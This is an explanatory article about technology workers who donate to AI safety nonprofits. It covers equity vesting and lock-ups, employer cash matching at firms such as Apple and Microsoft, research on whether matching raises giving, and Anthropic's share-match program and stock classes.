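# Technology-industry employees as donors to AI safety causes

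## Who the donors are and how they are paid

Technology workers who donate to AI safety causes fund nonprofit research, evaluation, policy and advocacy work that aims to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. Some give a few hundred dollars a year from a programmer's salary. Others work for the companies that build the most capable AI models, own shares worth millions of dollars, and have promised part of those shares to charity. Many of these donors became interested in AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where evidence and reasoning suggest a dollar does the most good.

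On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange, and thousands of its employees became rich on paper. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so nonprofits have not yet received much of the money they are preparing for. The donors are concentrated in one region and one social circle, and their wealth depends on the industry whose risks they would pay others to reduce.

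### What the money pays for

AI safety nonprofits spend most of their money paying skilled people. Some do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Others test models for dangerous abilities, as METR does, or track how fast AI is advancing, as Epoch AI does. Policy groups draft rules and try to get governments to adopt them, and PauseAI campaigns to stop AI development.

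Effective altruists rank causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* attributes the AI safety field's present form to its high scores on those criteria. (Transformer covers AI, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that is also a large funder of AI safety.) Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, gave Transformer a simpler reason for tech employees to choose this cause: they know their own industry better than anyone, so they may do more good by spending money to improve it. Kat Rosqueta, who runs a philanthropy center at the University of Pennsylvania, warned in the same article that people who have worked hard in one corner of tech have rarely had time to understand other people's problems. That concern applies more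 to causes such as malaria than to AI safety, because an engineer can read a safety evaluation and judge its quality.

Some of these donors also give to politicians. Transformer mentions an AI safety researcher who gave $129,000 to candidates and related political work in 2025, more than their income that year. Totals for charitable giving leave out campaign money.

### Three kinds of pay

An engineer at an ordinary firm, such as a bank or a maker of hospital software, earns a salary and perhaps a bonus. The money arrives every month and the engineer can donate it to a charity the same day, so only the size of the salary limits the gift.

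Large listed technology companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta pay many of their engineers a salary plus shares, which arrive in instalments. Because the shares trade on a stock market, an employee can usually sell them soon after receiving them, or donate them directly to a charity. Company rules often delay sales briefly by forbidding trading in the weeks around financial results.

Employees of AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also receive a salary and equity, meaning shares, options or rights to future shares in the company. Until a company lists, though, its staff have few chances to sell. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator before listing, confirms that its Class A stock had no public market until then. An Anthropic engineer in 2025 could therefore hold equity worth a million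 dollars and still have little besides a salary to donate from. Google DeepMind's staff are an exception because they hold shares in its parent company, Alphabet, which are publicly traded.

The sums at Anthropic are far outside the normal range for employee donors. *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) values the 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion restricted stock units in the final prospectus at the $83 offering price, or about $43.9 million for each of some 5,300 workers. That figure is before tax and the cost of turning options into shares. Employees pay an average of only $2.91 per option (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*), which takes about $5 billion off the total, but tax will take much more.

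The average is also misleading because early hires hold so much of the stock. Cameron cites estimates from Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. If those estimates are about right, the typical employee has around $10 million. These figures exclude the seven co-founders' separate, revocable promise to give away 80% of their wealth.

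### From grant to gift

A share award goes through several stages before a charity receives any money, and most of the confusion about how much AI employees are giving comes from mixing up these stages. For example, a hypothetical engineer named Ruth joins a private AI company in January 2023.

Her contract includes a **grant**, the company's promise of equity as part of her pay. Half is stock options, which let her buy shares later at a price fixed now. The other half is restricted stock units, which later become shares without her having to buy them. On her first day, the grant gives her nothing she can give away.

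Ruth's equity becomes hers through **vesting**. Her company uses a common schedule, in which a quarter of the grant vests after one year and the rest vests monthly over the next three. If she quits after eighteen months, she loses whatever has not vested. She still has to pay the fixed price to turn vested options into shares.

In early 2026 the company holds a **tender offer**, an organized sale in which employees of a private company can sell a limited number of shares at a set price. (Anthropic opened one in February 2026, for up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer.) Ruth sells a tenth of her shares. She has a large amount of cash for the first time, and she donates some of it.

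That November, the company holds its **IPO**, or initial public offering, its first sale of shares on a stock market. Ruth's shares now have a constantly changing market price, but she is under a **lock-up**, a period after an IPO in which insiders may not sell or transfer most of their shares. A gift counts as a transfer, so she cannot donate those shares to charity until the lock-up ends. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders.

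While she waits, Ruth can make a **share pledge**, a commitment to give shares to charity through a program her employer runs. The pledge may be sincere, and newspapers may include it in their totals, but charities can't use it to pay salaries.

In the spring of 2027 the lock-up ends and Ruth moves a block of shares into a **donor-advised fund**, a type of charitable account. Her gift is irrevocable and she can deduct it from her taxable income immediately, but no working charity receives any money until later, after she recommends which ones should get it. Canelakes points out that these funds have no annual payout requirement. Firms such as Daffy provide the accounts, and AsiaOne reports that Anthropic has partnered with several such providers.

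Her employer then adds a **match**. Large listed companies typically offer a cash match, a payment to the charity in proportion to the employee's gift, usually up to a yearly limit. Ruth's company offers an equity match, giving its own shares in proportion to hers. At Anthropic the ratio is up to three for one. In the autumn of 2028, nearly six years after her grant, Ruth recommends a donation to a nonprofit that tests AI models. Her friend at the hospital software firm, who gives from salary, could have done this quickly in 2023.

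### From earning to give to AI shares

Programmers were donating to AI safety long before AI companies made anyone rich. In the 2010s effective altruists promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the pay. Software suited this plan because it paid well early in a career and many effective altruists were already programmers. For the 2019 EA Survey, Rethink Charity asked people who identify with effective altruism in which fields they had at least three years of work experience or graduate study. Of the 1,206 who answered, 27% named software engineering, making it the most common field. The share was 42% among those who planned to earn to give.

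Little of the early money went to AI. Global health and poverty dominated the first surveys of the effective altruism community, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* Still, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization, ranked fourth among recipients of the donations respondents reported for 2013, behind three global poverty charities.

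Earning to give then became less common. Rethink Priorities' *Donation*, an analysis of the 2020 survey, puts the share of non-student respondents on that path at 38% in 2017, 34% in 2018, 26% in 2019 and 23% in 2020. Some of that fall comes from the wording, because the question asked about planned careers until 2019 and about current careers in 2020. The fall between 2017 and 2019 likely has a different cause, which is that effective altruists had begun to argue openly about whether earning to give should be the default or a path for a few.

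Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, had pledged to give away the fortune he made in cryptocurrency. His exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, and a court later convicted him of fraud. Nonprofits that had counted on his foundation's grants lost them or had to pay them back. In the 2022 survey, about 10% of respondents called earning to give their main career strategy. The figure had recovered to 15% by 2024, and Tremlett (2025), in *Debate*, asked the movement whether that was enough. Tremlett also cautioned that the figure depends heavily on how earning to give is defined, since some of the 15% probably give a tenth of their income without trying to earn as much as they can.

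By then a different kind of donor was appearing. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, from August 2026, quotes an essayist who calls AI wealth "the third wave of American philanthropy", after the industrial and internet fortunes. The article describes the employees and early investors who hold this wealth as committed to earning to give, which means choosing a well-paid job in order to donate. That seems too simple, because someone who joined a small AI company in 2021 because its research looked important did not choose the job for the money, even if the shares were worth $100 million five years later. The difference matters because people who plan from the start to donate have usually thought about where to give, while many newly rich AI staff will only be starting to think about it.

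### What surveys record about the sums

Data on the size of individual gifts is old, since the EA Survey last asked how much people gave in its 2020 edition, which covered gifts made in 2019. Of the 2,056 people who responded to Rethink Priorities' survey, 1,423 answered the donation question. The median gift was $528. The mean was much higher, at $7,516, because the top 1.3% gave 60% of the $10.7 million total. Respondents who were earning to give made up about 15% of those who stated a career and gave nearly half of the money. The median person in this group still gave only $2,000, or less than 5% of income, partly because many were new to the movement.

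Only 21% of respondents said anything about where their money went. They reported giving $418,403 to "long term and AI" charities, about 13.5% of the money that Rethink Priorities could assign to the four main cause groups. The category had two recipients, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Long-Term Future Fund, which also funds work outside AI. If the other respondents split their gifts in the same way, and the survey captured 30% of the movement's ordinary giving (roughly what Rethink Priorities assumes in its own extrapolation), total giving to the category would be near $5 million. That estimate covers effective altruists of every occupation, and the share given by programmers is unknown. In the same year, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, made $63 million in grants on AI risk.

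These surveys are a weak guide to the present. The $10.7 million that respondents together reported donating in 2019 is about a quarter of the average Anthropic employee's holding at the IPO price. The surveys also miss many people within the movement. Rethink Priorities cites earlier estimates that about 40% of highly engaged effective altruists respond, as do about 20% of people who have signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate a tenth of their income. The surveys probably undercount donors in particular, because less engaged people are the most likely to skip them and more often focus on giving. In the 2024 survey, which had 2,078 respondents, 38% of the less engaged named giving as their main way of doing good, compared with 17% of the highly engaged.

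The survey does not cover donors outside effective altruism. Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in the company's equity donation program. That would be about 2,600 people, more than answered the entire 2024 survey. Transformer counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. Registration for one conference is a poor measure of how many employees share the movement's views, but the gap between 30 and 2,600 means there could be many donors whose priorities nobody has surveyed.

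## Cash giving and employer matching at large technology companies

Cash matches at large technology companies usually add a dollar for every dollar an employee gives, up to a yearly limit of $10,000 or $15,000. An engineer who donates $5,000 from salary to an AI safety nonprofit can therefore get it $10,000. The limit makes these cash matches almost irrelevant to the richest AI company employees, since someone who gives away $1 million in a year gets about 1% extra. (Anthropic's match in shares works on a much larger scale.)

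Microsoft's *CY25 Max the Match* reports that employee donations and company matching totaled more than $255 million across all causes in 2025. The money went to 36,500 nonprofits and schools, an average of about $7,000 each. NVIDIA's *FY26 Foundation Annual Report* puts employee donations at the chip designer at more than $34 million in fiscal 2026 and company matching at nearly $30 million. AI safety probably receives a tiny part of each company's total, because employees can give to almost any charity.

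### How a match works

Suppose that Tom, a hypothetical engineer at Apple, wants to give $1,000 to METR, the model-testing nonprofit. He logs in to Apple's giving portal, which the software company Benevity runs for Apple and for many other employers, and searches for METR. Any charity he finds there has already passed a check of its legal status. He pays by credit card and Apple adds $1,000. In its staff guide, Apple promises to send both sums to the charity within 60 days. (The public copy of that guide has a 2014 copyright notice, so some details may be out of date, but Apple (2022) confirmed that it still matched both donations and volunteer hours.)

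Tom could also mail METR a check and upload the receipt to the portal afterwards. That is often better for a large gift, because card payments through a portal can carry a fee. In an older version of its rules, NVIDIA's *Matching Gifts Program*, the fee was up to 2.5%, which would take $250 out of a $10,000 donation. Some employers also let staff donate straight from their paychecks. Microsoft is one of them, according to Double the Donation's *Top Seattle Companies that Offer Employee Payroll Giving*. (Double the Donation sells data on matching programs to nonprofits.)

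The employer makes the final decision on a match, and Apple reserves the right to refuse one even when the paperwork is in order. Payment is also slow. Under NVIDIA's older rules, the company collected each month's donations and match requests and paid them out the following month, so a charity received September's money in the last ten days of October.

A donation match can fail at several points. At Apple, the charity may not be in the matching portal, which is most likely for a new or very small AI safety group. An employee can nominate it, but Apple then has to vet it, which can take several months for charities outside the United States, and the charity has to accept Apple's terms. The terms forbid the charity from naming Apple as a contributor. Apple also forbids employees to publicize their match requests or use their position at the company to raise funds. Rules like these make it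 harder for outsiders to learn how much tech workers give to AI safety.

Employees can also miss the deadline for requesting a match, which each company sets for itself. Google's staff have until 31 January of the year after the gift. Cisco closed its 2025 match on 30 December. NVIDIA used to allow 180 days, but only within the same fiscal year, which ends in late January. Apple's staff guide lists 12 months, while Double the Donation lists one month. Employees should rely on the deadline in their company's portal and file the request on the day they donate.

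Employees can use up their yearly matching allowance before they give to AI safety. NVIDIA matched gifts in the order they arrived, so someone who used the full allowance on a gift to a university in the spring had no matching funds left for an AI safety gift in the autumn. Employees also could not carry unused allowance forward. Volunteer hours often draw on the same allowance.

### What six companies offer

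Old matching terms stay online for years, so a donor who searches the web can easily find the wrong limit. NVIDIA once matched up to $2,500 and now matches up to $10,000. Google's *Wrapping up a year of impact with holiday giving*, published after the 2017 hurricanes, gave the company's limit as $6,000. Double the Donation's *Google’s In-Kind Donation Program Guidelines* gives the current limit as $10,000. Google's careers page still lists donation matching as a benefit, without an amount.

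Meta's terms are the least certain. *Meta matching gifts for Wounded Warriors*, by the veterans' charity Warriors Fund, lists a 1:1 match of up to $10,000, but the charity took those terms from public listings, not from Meta. I would treat them as unconfirmed until a Meta employee checks the internal portal.

Amazon has no general match and, as Warriors Fund notes, has matched gifts only in particular campaigns. In 2019 it matched donations to 20 nonprofits that worked on housing and homelessness around Seattle and Arlington, Virginia, and the campaign raised $9 million. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Amazon matched up to $5 million in staff donations to a handful of relief organizations. Neither campaign covered gifts to AI safety nonprofits.

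| Company | Match and yearly limit | Volunteer grant | Restrictions | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1:1 up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 for disaster and international relief | $10 an hour | No retirees | Double the Donation, undated |
| Microsoft | 1:1 up to $15,000 | $25 an hour | Charity must register with Benevity | Microsoft, 2025 |
| Apple | 1:1 up to $10,000, including volunteer grants | $25 an hour | No political or religious purposes, family foundations or community trusts; no interns or contractors | Apple, 2014 copyright notice |
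| Meta | 1:1 up to $10,000, unconfirmed | None listed | None listed | Warriors Fund, undated |
| Amazon | No general match | None listed | Campaigns cover only charities that Amazon chooses | Warriors Fund, undated; Amazon, on 2019 |
| NVIDIA | Up to $10,000, including volunteer grants; 1:1 under older rules | $30 an hour | Older rules: no gifts that buy a benefit, no groups that discriminate | NVIDIA, about 2025; NVIDIA, older rules; Double the Donation, undated |

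Volunteer grants are useful to AI safety groups because they provide money on top of skilled engineering work that these groups need. If a Microsoft engineer volunteers 100 hours to fix a nonprofit's evaluation software, the nonprofit could also receive $2,500 from Microsoft.

### Which AI safety organizations qualify

Microsoft, Apple and NVIDIA have roughly the same legal requirement, that the recipient be a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code or the foreign equivalent. Many AI safety organizations easily meet this requirement, but some of the field's money goes to groups and people that do not.

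The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is itself a 501(c)(3) charity, so a gift to it should normally earn a match. A match is least certain at Apple, which excludes donations "for primarily political or religious purposes" and asks charities to certify that they are not political in nature. The institute now puts much of its effort into arguing for an international halt to developing superhuman AI. US law lets a charity do that within limits, but a cautious reviewer at Apple might still refuse to match the gift.

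The Long-Term Future Fund is a regranting fund, which collects donations and passes them on as grants. It is part of a larger registered charity, so donors give to that charity and name the fund. Donations to projects with a fiscal sponsor work the same way. The sponsor is a charity that receives and manages money for a project that has no charitable status of its own. An employee who searches the portal for the fund or project by name may find nothing and need to search for the parent charity or sponsor instead. Apple requires the charity to spend the match on whatever purpose the employee specified, so a match meant for a small project may not be spent on the charity's other work.

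Gifts to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund don't qualify for employer matching because it is a 501(c)(4) organization, a type that can lobby far more freely than charities can. Gifts to its sister organization, the Center for AI Safety, do qualify because it is a 501(c)(3) charity. Gifts to political candidates and individuals don't qualify. An engineer can't get a match for paying an independent researcher directly, but can get one for a gift to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to such researchers among others.

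Eligibility is harder to determine for foreign groups. All three companies' policies allow donations to foreign charities, but the group must have charitable status in its own country and pass vetting. A volunteer network in Berlin with a bank account but no legal status would not qualify. Apple also holds international donations until a charity has accumulated at least $250.

These rules favor donations to research charities over lobbying groups. If an Apple employee gives $1,000 to a research charity, it receives $2,000, while a lobbying group would receive only the original $1,000. Even if the employee thinks the lobbying group does 1.5 times as much good with each dollar, giving to the charity would do more good until the employee reaches the matching limit. This incentive comes from the tax code and Apple's matching policy, which were not written with AI risk in mind.

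Some employers match gifts from donor-advised funds. Apple matches gifts from a charitable fund in the employee's name, and NVIDIA's older rules allowed this too. An employee who moved shares into such a fund years ago could give $10,000 a year from it to AI safety nonprofits and have the employer match the full amount.

### Giving $20,000 under a $10,000 limit

Say Tom has $20,000 to give to METR in December 2026. If he gives it all at once, Apple matches the first $10,000 and METR gets $30,000. If he gives $10,000 in December and $10,000 in January, each gift falls under a different year's limit, so Apple matches both and METR gets $40,000. Half of his tax deduction also moves to 2027.

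But this only works if Tom would otherwise have left his 2027 allowance unused. If he gives $20,000 every year, he already reaches the limit, and changing the dates wouldn't increase the match. Over two years he gives $40,000, Apple adds $20,000 and METR gets $60,000. Splitting suits a one-off gift, such as one from a bonus or a sale of shares, but it becomes less attractive as the gift grows. To get a match on all of a $50,000 gift, Tom would need five years' allowances, and the last would not open until January 2030, which is a long wait if he thinks dangerous AI may be close.

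Economists describe a match as a cut in the price of giving, where the price is what the donor pays for each dollar the charity receives. If the employer adds *m* dollars per dollar donated, the price is 1/(1 + *m*). Tom pays 50 cents per dollar METR receives on his first $10,000, because Apple matches each dollar he gives. Above the limit, the price returns to a dollar. If Tom was going to give $20,000 anyway, the match gives him no reason to give more, though METR still receives $10,000 from Apple.

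### Whether matching creates new giving

A match moves some of the company's money to charity, but it is harder to tell whether employees also give more of their own. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on the subject. In August 2005, Karlan and List worked with a liberal US nonprofit that campaigns on civil liberties and sent fundraising letters to 50,083 of its previous donors. A random third, 16,687 people, got the ordinary letter. The other 33,396 got the same letter with an extra paragraph announcing that a fellow member would match their donation, and a reply card with the details.

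Karlan and List also varied the terms of the match at random. Some recipients read that the matching donor would add $1 for each dollar they gave, others $2 or $3. The stated maximum for the whole match was $25,000, $50,000 or $100,000, and some letters gave no maximum. They also varied the suggested gift on the reply card.

Offering a match raised the share of letter recipients who donated by 22% and the amount donated per letter by 19%, not counting the matching funds. Because the two increases are similar, the match seems to have worked by attracting more donors rather than larger gifts.

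Higher match ratios did not bring in more money, even though a 3:1 match cuts the donor's price of giving a charity one dollar to 25 cents, half the price under a 1:1 match. This result fits poorly with the simple economic prediction that people buy more of something when it gets cheaper, and with the advice of fundraising consultants, who had recommended generous ratios for years. People seem to respond to whether a match exists much more than to its size.

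The effect of the match also varied by state. It raised revenue per letter by 55% in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 and did very little in the others. Most tech workers who give to AI safety live in places like those other states, but I wouldn't infer much from that. The effect may come from being a liberal donor in a conservative state, which has no obvious equivalent in AI safety.

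Later experiments are less encouraging. Karlan, List and Shafir (2011), in *Small matches and charitable giving*, wrote to nearly 20,000 past donors and found only weak evidence that a match worked. Across the full sample, giving rose only after the match deadline had passed. Active supporters tended to respond well, while people who had stopped giving either ignored the offer or gave less. Karlan and List also describe an experiment by Stephan Meier with students in Zurich. A 50% match made students more likely to contribute at first, but those who had received it went on to give less than the control group.

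Reviews of the literature are more positive. *Matching Schemes and Public Goods* (Epperson and Reif, 2017) found that in most studies a match increases the total the charity receives without reducing what donors themselves give. *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) pooled 137 estimates of elasticity, the proportional change in giving divided by the proportional change in its price, from 26 experimental papers. For the total that charities received, the average elasticity was −2.44 under matches and −0.73 under rebates, which return part of the gift to the donor as a tax deduction does. In theory, a match and a rebate that cut the price equally should have the same effect. The gap between them is smaller in field experiments.

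The elasticity of −2.44 makes the effect on donors' own giving look larger than it is, because the total includes the match itself. A 1:1 match halves the price of giving, so if donors give the same amount as before, the total doubles and the elasticity is already −2. An elasticity of −2.44 means that the total rises by 122%, which requires donors to give only about 11% more of their own money. The raw average elasticity for donors' own spending under matches was −0.63, or about 30% more. Both conversions are rough, because Clochard and colleagues used each paper's own elasticity where it reported one, and not every paper calculates it the same way. They also found signs of publication bias, and the effect got smaller when they corrected for it. An increase of 10% to 30% in donors' own giving seems a reasonable reading of the experiments, and Karlan and List's 19% falls in the middle.

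I am much less sure that this carries over to Google or Apple. The pooled experiments mostly used students or past donors to a charity. Karlan and List excluded anyone who had previously given more than $1,000, and a survey of the nonprofit's donors had found that 60% were over 65. A 30-year-old engineer deciding what to do with $10,000 is much younger than most of those donors and is deciding about a much larger sum. The letters also told people about the match as they were deciding whether to give, whereas a workplace match is listed in a benefits portal all year and has no effect on an employee who forgets about it. Experiments that track gifts to one charity can't show whether the extra money came out of donations to another.

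Company figures also don't show whether higher matching limits increase giving. NVIDIA's employee donations rose by nearly 28% in fiscal 2026 and its matching by 34%, but its staff also grew richer as the share price rose. A proper test would be to raise the limit for randomly chosen employees and compare their donations with those of other employees over several years.

The uncertainty matters less for an engineer who was going to donate anyway. The rich donor behind a public matching campaign might well have given the money regardless, but Apple most likely keeps the $10,000 if Tom never files the request.

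## How Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of shares

Anthropic gives up to three of its own shares to charity for every share an employee gives. Employees who joined in 2024 or earlier get a three-for-one match on up to half of their equity. Those who joined later get a one-for-one match on up to a quarter. The seven co-founders cannot take part. Canelakes draws the two ratios from the program's plan documents, which Anthropic filed with its S-1 in October 2026.

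The limit is the biggest difference between Anthropic's program and the cash matches at large technology companies. Apple matches up to $10,000 per employee each year. Anthropic's limit is a fraction of the employee's equity, so its dollar value rises with the share price. An early employee with $10 million of equity can give $5 million, and the company will add another $15 million.

### What an early employee and a later hire can give

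Suppose two engineers joined Anthropic, Hannah in 2022 and Victor in 2025. Each has 40,000 shares, worth about $3.5 million at the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November 2026. Each donates as many shares as Anthropic will match.

| | Hannah (joined 2022) | Victor (joined 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 3 for 1 | 1 for 1 |
| Limit | Half of equity | A quarter of equity |
| Shares the employee gives | 20,000 | 10,000 |
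| Shares Anthropic adds | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Total for charity | 80,000 shares, about $7.0 million | 20,000 shares, about $1.75 million |
| Shares the employee keeps | 20,000, about $1.75 million | 30,000, about $2.6 million |

Hannah gives twice as many shares as Victor, but with Anthropic's match, charities receive four times as many. Up to the matching limit, Hannah contributes 25 cents of each dollar that charities receive, and Victor contributes 50 cents. Beyond the limit, they each contribute the full dollar. If Hannah gave away all 40,000 of her shares, Anthropic would still add only 60,000, and charities would receive 100,000.

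Assuming equal grants keeps the comparison simple but favors Victor. Anthropic's shares were worth far less in 2022, so a job offer with the same dollar value of equity included many more of them. The gap between real early employees and recent hires is usually much wider than four to one.

### When the terms changed

Anthropic was advertising the three-for-one match to job applicants in 2022, when its shares could easily have ended up worthless. By early 2025 its careers page offered new staff a one-for-one match on up to 25% of their grant. Employees who had joined and pledged under the old terms kept them. It is less clear which match applies to someone who joined in 2023 but had pledged nothing when the terms changed. Canelakes says the ratio depends on how long the employee has been at the company, which suggests they would still get three for one.

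The old match gave people who already planned to donate a strong reason to join Anthropic. Suppose an engineer in 2022 had offers from Anthropic and from a company with no match, each with $1 million of equity, and planned to give half of the equity away. At Anthropic, charities would get $2 million and the engineer would keep $500,000. The other company would have to offer $2.5 million of equity to produce the same result. The program probably attracted people who cared about giving, so the high take-up among early staff may reflect who applied as much as the match itself.

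Cost is the most plausible reason for the change. Under the old terms, Anthropic could owe up to 1.5 new shares for every share it granted to an employee, because employees could pledge half the grant and have it matched three to one. The new terms cut that maximum to a quarter of a share. At the IPO, employees held options and stock units covering about 2.8 billion shares. If the old terms had applied to all of them and everyone had pledged the maximum, Anthropic would have owed charities 4.2 billion shares, or about 23% of the roughly 18 billion shares implied by the $1.5 trillion valuation. Under the new terms, it would have owed at most 700 million, or about 4%.

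The lower ratio may not discourage many people from giving. In Karlan and List's fundraising experiment, a 3:1 match raised no more from donors than a 1:1 match, although those donors were giving small checks, not millions of dollars in stock. The lower limit of 25% of equity could matter more, because an employee who joined in 2025 and wants to give away half of their equity gets no match on half of that gift.

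### From pledge to gift

An employee starts by pledging some of their equity through the program. The pledge can come years before the gift, since employees cannot give shares that have not vested. If Hannah's equity is in options, she also has to buy the shares before she can give them. At the average option price of $2.91, her 20,000 shares would cost about $58,000, plus any tax due.

How firmly a pledge binds an employee depends on what they signed. The phrase "voluntary, revocable" in the S-1 describes the co-founders' separate promise, so it doesn't settle the question for staff. US courts do enforce some promises to charity, most often when the charity has relied on the money, for example by starting construction on a building. But an employee may pledge shares without naming a charity, which makes it unclear who could sue. It is safer to treat pledged shares as money that employees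 intend to give.

Hannah has a strong reason to follow through on her pledge. If she kept her 20,000 shares, she would be $1.75 million richer before tax, but charities would lose $7 million. She would also have to explain her decision to colleagues, many of whom have made the same pledge.

The gift becomes final when Hannah transfers the shares, typically to a donor-advised fund, though she can't transfer most of them until the lock-up ends. Anthropic then adds its matching shares. Hannah now has influence over about $7 million of charitable money, including $5.3 million from Anthropic's match.

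Anthropic's share match favours research charities over lobbying groups even more than cash matching does. Donor-advised funds generally make grants to charities, and not to 501(c)(4) lobbying groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Hannah should prefer a lobbying group only if it does more than four times as much good per dollar as the best charity. For an Apple engineer, the threshold is twice as much good, and it applies to $10,000 rather than Hannah's $1.75 million. She could sell some of her other shares and give the proceeds to a lobbying group, but she would pay tax on the sale and get no match.

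### Shares without votes

The matching shares appear to be Class N stock, which has no vote. Anthropic used the same class to endow its Public Benefit Fund, a separate company fund. Class N is part of an unusual share structure: the company has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic describes the classes in its S-1 as follows.

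| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buyers in the IPO, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than co-founders | On a few matters only | None |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake | Elects a majority of the board | None |

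Only Class A and Class N shares would have financial value to a charity. Class E stock gives employees a limited say in the company but no economic rights.

Class N shares should be about as good as Class A shares for a charity that plans to sell them. The two classes have identical rights apart from voting and conversion, and a Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated outsider. Suppose a donor-advised fund receives 60,000 Class N shares because of Hannah's gift and later sells them on Nasdaq. The fund has no vote while it holds the shares, but the buyer gets Class A shares with one vote each, and so has no reason to pay less for them.

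Anthropic benefits because it can give away a large amount of stock without giving up any influence over the company. The charities lose little in practice, because the co-founders' Class F share already has 50.1% of the general vote and charities could not outvote them even with Class A shares. An AI safety organization could not use Class N shares to vote against management, but it probably wouldn't hold the shares anyway, because a donor-advised fund usually sells donated stock and sends its grants in cash.

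### The chief executive's proxies

Two charities that own Anthropic shares have also signed over their votes to Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found the two irrevocable proxies among the contracts filed with the S-1. A proxy is a written authority to vote someone else's shares, and because these are irrevocable, the charities cannot simply take their votes back.

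Class N shares have no general vote to sign over, so the proxies presumably cover voting shares that employees or other early holders donated. The two charities could be sponsors of donor-advised funds, since these are the charities most likely to receive large blocks of stock from many employees, but this is a guess.

Under the proxies, each charity still owns its shares and, subject to any limits on sales, can sell them to fund grants. But when an employee gives voting shares to either of these two charities, the votes go to Amodei, the head of the company. That is uncomfortable for a donor who wants outsiders to have more say over how Anthropic handles risk. The 50.1% vote attached to Class F matters much more, though, because it would keep the co-founders in control even if Amodei gave up both proxies.

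### How many employees take part, and how much they have pledged

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the match, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). This is very high for a program in which people give up part of their pay, but someone who pledges 1% of their equity counts the same as someone who pledges half.

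The best measure of the program's size is the number of shares Anthropic has set aside. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, reports that the company reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that staff made before 30 September 2026. The technology news site TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the match would add roughly $53 billion, based on the price of about $95 a share early on the first day of trading. The pledged and matching shares were worth about $21 billion and $49 billion, respectively, at the 23 November close of $87.64, and about $20 billion and $46 billion at the $83 offering price.

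These estimates also give an idea of who is pledging. A match of $53 billion on pledges of $23 billion is an average of 2.3 to 1, which lies between the program's two ratios. If *x* is the fraction of pledged value on the three-for-one terms, then

3*x* + 1(1 − *x*) = 53/23 ≈ 2.3

and *x* comes to about 0.65. Early employees would then have pledged about $15 billion, drawing $45 billion from the company, and later hires about $8 billion, drawing $8 billion. Nearly four-fifths of the combined $76 billion would come from the pledges of people who joined by the end of 2024. These people were choosing to work at a much smaller and riskier company, and their views on where to give may differ from those of the thousands who came later.

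The 65% depends on the $23 billion pledge estimate, which is weaker than the estimate of the match. The match figure is close to a simple multiplication, since 550 million shares at $95 come to about $52 billion. The pledge figure has to be worked out backwards from the reserve, and it depends on the mix of old and new terms. Staff would have pledged only about $17 billion if every pledge were on three-for-one terms, and about $52 billion if every pledge were one for one. TechCrunch's number is near the bottom of that range, which fits with early employees holding most of the stock, but the 65% could just reflect TechCrunch's own assumption about the mix.

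If the $23 billion figure is about right, most participants are well below the limit. That amount is roughly 240 million shares, or about 9% of the 2.8 billion in the employee pool. If the half of staff who take part hold half of that pool, they have pledged about 17% of their equity on average, compared with limits of 50% and 25%. This estimate is rough because the pool leaves out shares that employees already own outright, and participants may be richer or poorer than their colleagues. Still, pledges seem to have a lot of room to grow. If the plan lets people add to a pledge on the old terms, an early employee who has pledged 10% could raise that to 50% and get five times as much from the company.

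Larger published figures include money from outside the match. The Associated Press reports Anthropic's statement that about 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", but that includes the 5% that went to the Public Benefit Fund, a company Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people as examples of possible uses of the fund. Employees can secure more money for AI safety through the match, which follows their choices of charity, but they have no such say over the fund.

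### Who pays for the match

Anthropic's shareholders pay for the match. The company creates new shares and gives them away, so each existing share represents a slightly smaller part of the business. The 550 million reserved shares are about 3% of the roughly 18 billion at the IPO. Someone with $10,000 of Anthropic stock therefore contributes about $300 to charities that Anthropic's employees choose.

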